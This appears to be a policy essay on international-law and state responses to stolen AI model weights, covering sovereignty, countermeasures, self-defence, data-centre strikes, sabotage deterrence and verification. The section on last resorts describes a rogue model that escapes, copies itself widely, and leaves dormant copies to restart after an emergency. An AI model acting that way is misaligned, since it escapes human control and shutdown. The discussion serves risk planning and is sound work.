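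The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property may apply even before anyone uses a stolen model for an attack. It requires members to let companies prevent others from dishonestly acquiring or using their trade secrets. China and Russia are members, while Iran and North Korea are not. If Chinese courts refused to hear an American developer's case, China might be in breach. But the American government would have to bring the complaint, and China could appeal a ruling against it to a body that has had no judges for years. The agreement also has a broad exception for national security.

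A government can become responsible for a theft it did not order. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had made the occupation its own act by approving it and keeping it going. A Russian ministry that took over a gang's stolen model would be in a somewhat similar position. But Iran's leaders approved the occupation publicly, which a government hosting a stolen model in secret would not do.

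### Whether the theft itself is a breach

If a state's own hackers took the weights, the victim would rather rely on the theft than on the hosting. International law has traditionally not prohibited spying as such. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments into three camps on whether hacking into another country's computers violates its sovereignty:

- France and the African Union, which has 55 members, say that any unauthorised access by a state does.
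- Most Western governments require physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with the work of government.
- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the developer's systems working as well as before, so only states that take the strict French and African view can easily call the theft unlawful. Kurosaki argues that this puts the United States and Britain in an awkward position, because they kept the standard loose to protect their own hacking and now want the law to protect their AI systems from hacking by others. Kurosaki expects such interests to push states towards the strict view, but does not say that the United States must adopt it.

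Kurosaki usefully compares the theft of model weights to a case from 2015, when the United States discovered that hackers had taken the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from a government personnel office. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki replies that those records were information about the country's capabilities, whereas model weights are a capability. This is a good reason to take the theft of weights more seriously. But Kurosaki also says that a state which loses the weights loses the capability, which goes too far because the developer still has a copy.

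The prediction is less convincing. Kurosaki cites the American export-control entry for weights as a sign that the US government considers them vital to national security, but BIS deleted that entry in November. A government that values its own weights highly may also prefer to improve their security rather than stop spying on Chinese laboratories. China says it supports sovereignty in cyberspace, yet American officials accuse it of hacking. Kurosaki correctly points out that a rule remains intact when a state breaks it and denies doing so, but such a rule would not have kept anyone's weights safe.

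### Countermeasures and cyber operations

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the victim of a breach may use to make the other state comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The victim normally has to offer to negotiate and demand that the other state stop. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the other state complies. The United States might, for instance, suspend Chinese airlines' treaty rights to land at American airports until China gave up a stolen model. It would have trouble judging whether China had complied, because China could hand over the model and keep a copy. If China was not responsible for the breach, the suspension would be unlawful.

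A more direct response would be to hack into the host's computers and delete the copy. On the strict view of sovereignty, this would also be a breach, so the United States would have to justify it as a countermeasure. On the looser view, a quiet deletion that damaged nothing else might not break any rule. The American position therefore makes it harder for Washington to call the theft unlawful but easier to justify deleting the copy. This trade-off suits the United States reasonably well, since it probably has the best hackers.

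A state can also plead necessity, which does not require a breach by anyone. Kurosaki calls this plea narrow and contested, because it requires a grave and imminent danger. It might cover action against a model that terrorists were about to use to make a pathogen, but hardly against one that was sorting a security service's intercepted messages.

An operation has to reach every copy, including the backups. The operation against the REvil ransomware gang is an encouraging precedent. Reuters reported in 2021 that American agencies and their allies had broken into the gang's servers. When the gang restored its systems from a backup, it restarted some that the police already controlled.

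But suppose the intruders have a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all *n* copies is then 0.9^*n*, which is 35 per cent for ten copies and about half a per cent for fifty. A disconnected drive in a safe would survive any such operation. The intruders could still interrupt the host's work for a while and make the host spend time looking for them.

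### Armed force and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. China and Russia can veto any authorisation, so a state wanting to bomb a data centre would nearly always have to claim self-defence.

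Self-defence requires an armed attack, and copying a file is not one, however valuable the file is. Terranova's examples of what most states would accept as armed attacks include cyber operations that kill people or significantly damage property. Using the stolen model to wreck a power grid could therefore give the attacked state a right of self-defence. Many states also accept force against an imminent attack, but having a model that could help with an attack does not make one imminent, just as having an army does not.

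The law is more complicated if a private group carries out the attack from another state's territory. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, examines several approaches, some of which are attempts to hold the territorial state responsible. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim may use force against the group without the territorial state's consent if that state will not or cannot stop the group, even if the state is not responsible for the attack. Supporters of the doctrine often cite an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels.

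Terranova cites a survey of how states have treated the doctrine, based largely on their statements about the campaign against Islamic State in Syria.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Expressly invoked it | United States, Britain, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Turkey, Israel, Russia |
| Used similar reasoning | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | France, Denmark, Norway, India and others |
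| Objected | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba |

Russia is in the first group because it used the argument in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia. In 2014, however, it condemned the American-led coalition for acting in Syria without consent, so governments' views of the doctrine seem to depend a good deal on which state is using force and against whom.

The list of objectors is also too short. Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN, says that many governments reject the doctrine entirely. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018) concluded that the doctrine had not won the consistent and widespread support that a new rule of customary law needs. The doctrine was still deeply contested in July 2026, according to *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, 2026), an article about Israel's September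 2025 attack on Hamas leaders in Qatar.

Even the doctrine's supporters require an actual or imminent armed attack. It would therefore not allow a state to bomb a gang in Russia merely because the gang had a stolen model and the police would not seize it.

Terranova proposes dropping the word "unable" where groups attack with AI, because poor countries will often be unable to stop such attacks and would lose the protection of their borders through no fault of their own. This change would make little difference to most hosts of stolen models. A poor country may lack the skills to defend against a model's attacks, but its police can still unplug a rack of chips once they are told where it is, unless it is in territory the government does not control.

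### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Armed forces have now attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The attacks interrupted banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

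The strikes are a poor legal precedent for attacking a host of a stolen model. They took place during a war, and Iran said it was attacking Amazon for supporting the American military. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* covers only whether the buildings were lawful targets, not whether Iran was entitled to use force at all. The buildings were lawful targets if they contributed effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying them offered a definite military advantage. There was no public evidence that any military was using them.

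By the same test, a data centre would be a lawful target in wartime if an enemy army was running a stolen model there to plan operations, but not if engineers had fine-tuned the model there the year before and the centre now did only civilian work.

Lawyers disagree about whether backups matter when weighing the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians. Just Security argues that an attacker gains less from destroying a site if the same data is available elsewhere, so the attack justifies less civilian harm. UNIDIR says the attacker should ignore backups when judging the advantage. Just Security's approach makes more sense for a stolen model, because an attack on one site would destroy some chips but leave the host with another copy of the model.

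The experience of Amazon's customers supports this. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company said in September it could not restore data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. A host could also resume from copies, but Iran or Russia would have trouble replacing the chips. An air strike could therefore seriously set back a national programme, though it would do little to a host that needs only four servers.

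### Deterring rivals by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. Superintelligence is their word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue as follows:

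1. A state that is about to build superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it.
2. The rivals can sabotage the project fairly easily.
3. Each state therefore expects its rivals to wreck any attempt to dominate the others.
4. So no state makes a serious attempt.

They describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They count stealing a rival's weights as covert sabotage.

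In 2025 three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the proposal's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas states following this proposal would strike before one, which is closer to preventive war. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or agree on how much progress would justify sabotage. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a similar point about breakthroughs in algorithms, which may not be visible in satellite photographs. Mueller has since co-written an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), which recommends that the United States make itself more resilient instead of trying to restrict the pace of AI.

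Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this, and suggest inspections and clearly announced steps of escalation. But they assume that satellite images make undeclared data centres easy to find, which is not true of small ones.

The scheme works even less well against a small hidden copy. It suits training runs, which are large and take months, so sabotage can waste a great deal of work. A host that is only running a finished model can restart it from a backup in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to spare data centres that serve consumers, which look much like one serving a stolen model from the outside. They do not expect deterrence to work on terrorists or small pariah states, and would rely on keeping chips and weights away from them, which does not help once the weights have been stolen.

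A host with nuclear weapons might still fear the lower rungs of the ladder, such as hacking, since the scheme is meant for nuclear powers and they already hack each other. The United States would be very unlikely to bomb a Chinese laboratory over a stolen model that a free one might match in half a year. A threat to bomb it would be more believable if the laboratory were using the model to build superintelligence, which would need data centres large enough to find. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, but it could run its copy on rented chips in another country.

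### Last resorts against a model with many hosts

If a model has escaped and copied itself to thousands of machines, there might be no host government that other states could usefully threaten. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers three things the United States could try, alone and at short notice, if such a model threatened humanity.

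The first option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. The pulse from one explosion would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be better protected than most buildings. The explosions would also cripple the power grids people need, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back.

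Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not be possible. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which computers rely on to turn website names into numerical addresses. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut these servers down. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable model could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Even if the shutdown worked, the model would remain on its machines, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

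Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs. Some, which the study calls digital vermin, would spread quickly and use up the computing power that the escaped model needs. Others would find and delete its copies. These programs could use whole data centres, while the escaped model would have to steal computing power. But a program with enough freedom to defeat the model might itself escape control, and one with strict limits might fail. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative, and concludes that prevention matters most.

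None of the three is much use against a host that wants to keep its copy, because the host can run the model on a closed network in a shielded room, out of reach of a pulse, an internet shutdown or a hunting program. Where the location is known, Vermeer would prefer to cut the power to the data centre. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that an escaped model may leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart after the emergency ends. Removing them would require either cooperation between countries or intrusions into other countries without their consent.

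### When a host would give up its copy

An unwitting host will usually give up the copy as soon as it learns about it. A government that is using the model needs a reason to do so. It may fear the model, particularly if the model escaped by itself and might have its own aims. A deal is easiest to reach once free models have overtaken the copy, because the government then loses little by deleting it, although the victim also gains little from the deletion.

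The victim state could also offer something in return, such as lawful access to a newer model on the developer's servers, which would bring the host's use back under the developer's technical control. But such an offer would also show every other government that stealing a model can get it better terms.

Other states may find it easier to get a host state to promise not to steal than to get it to return a particular file. In September 2015, while American officials were preparing sanctions, China and the United States agreed that neither would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to decline for a time, but the decline had started before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement did not cover spying for military purposes, so it would not protect a model that the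 Chinese army wanted.

### How anyone could check

South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and inspectors verified this by comparing its production records with the uranium it still had. That worked because uranium, unlike a model, cannot be copied. If a host state hands over ten drives with the stolen model on them, nobody can tell whether it kept another copy.

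Inspectors can verify narrower claims. They can watch a drive being shredded, or fill a device's entire memory with random data and then have the device send it all back. If the data comes back correctly, the device has no room left for the stolen file. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik worked out a version of this test for small devices in 2010. The test proves that one device is clean, but the host may still have copies on other devices.

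Inspectors might also check what the host's chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre declares what its chips have done and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on machines both sides trust. The data centre then shows that its unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

This accounting would have to be far more exact to rule out a single running copy. Suppose China has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. A host running one copy on 32 of them would use 0.0064 per cent of the country's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99 per cent. A national programme on 25,000 chips would use 5 per cent, which inspectors might well notice. An agreement could therefore credibly limit how widely a government uses a stolen model, but could not guarantee that the model is gone.

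### Resolution 1540 and recent declarations

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan's confession. It requires every state to deny help to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such activity a crime, and to control the materials involved. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it has no power to punish those that do little.

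A similar resolution on AI could require every state to ban the possession of stolen weights above some level of danger, and to make cloud companies check who rents large numbers of chips. It would settle part of the argument about due diligence, because a government that tolerated a known host would break a clear rule. It would help most in countries that lack relevant laws but don't particularly want to shelter thieves.

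Resolution 1540 may already have covered some models. It applies to technology on national control lists that could help someone design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. When model weights were on the US control list, a lawyer could have argued that the resolution covered a model able to help make a biological weapon. The argument is weaker now that BIS has deleted the entry.

The resolution is a much less promising template for dealing with governments. It concerns private groups, and the five permanent members could support it because it did not touch their own arsenals. China and Russia would presumably veto any text requiring them to surrender a stolen model, and the United States might not want foreign inspectors in its data centres either. The Council would also have to define a dangerous model and update the definition every few months as free models improved.

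The declarations of 2026 do not fill the gap. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, TNW reported. A theft of weights would presumably count as a serious incident, so the signatories might at least warn each other. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Neither report mentions any duty on states that host stolen models.

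The American-led Pax Silica declaration comes closer. Kurosaki counts 24 signatories, including Britain, Japan and Australia, that have committed to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They could agree to shut down any stolen model on their territory within a day of a credible warning. That would leave a thief with fewer places to rent chips, although most of these governments would probably help even without such an agreement.
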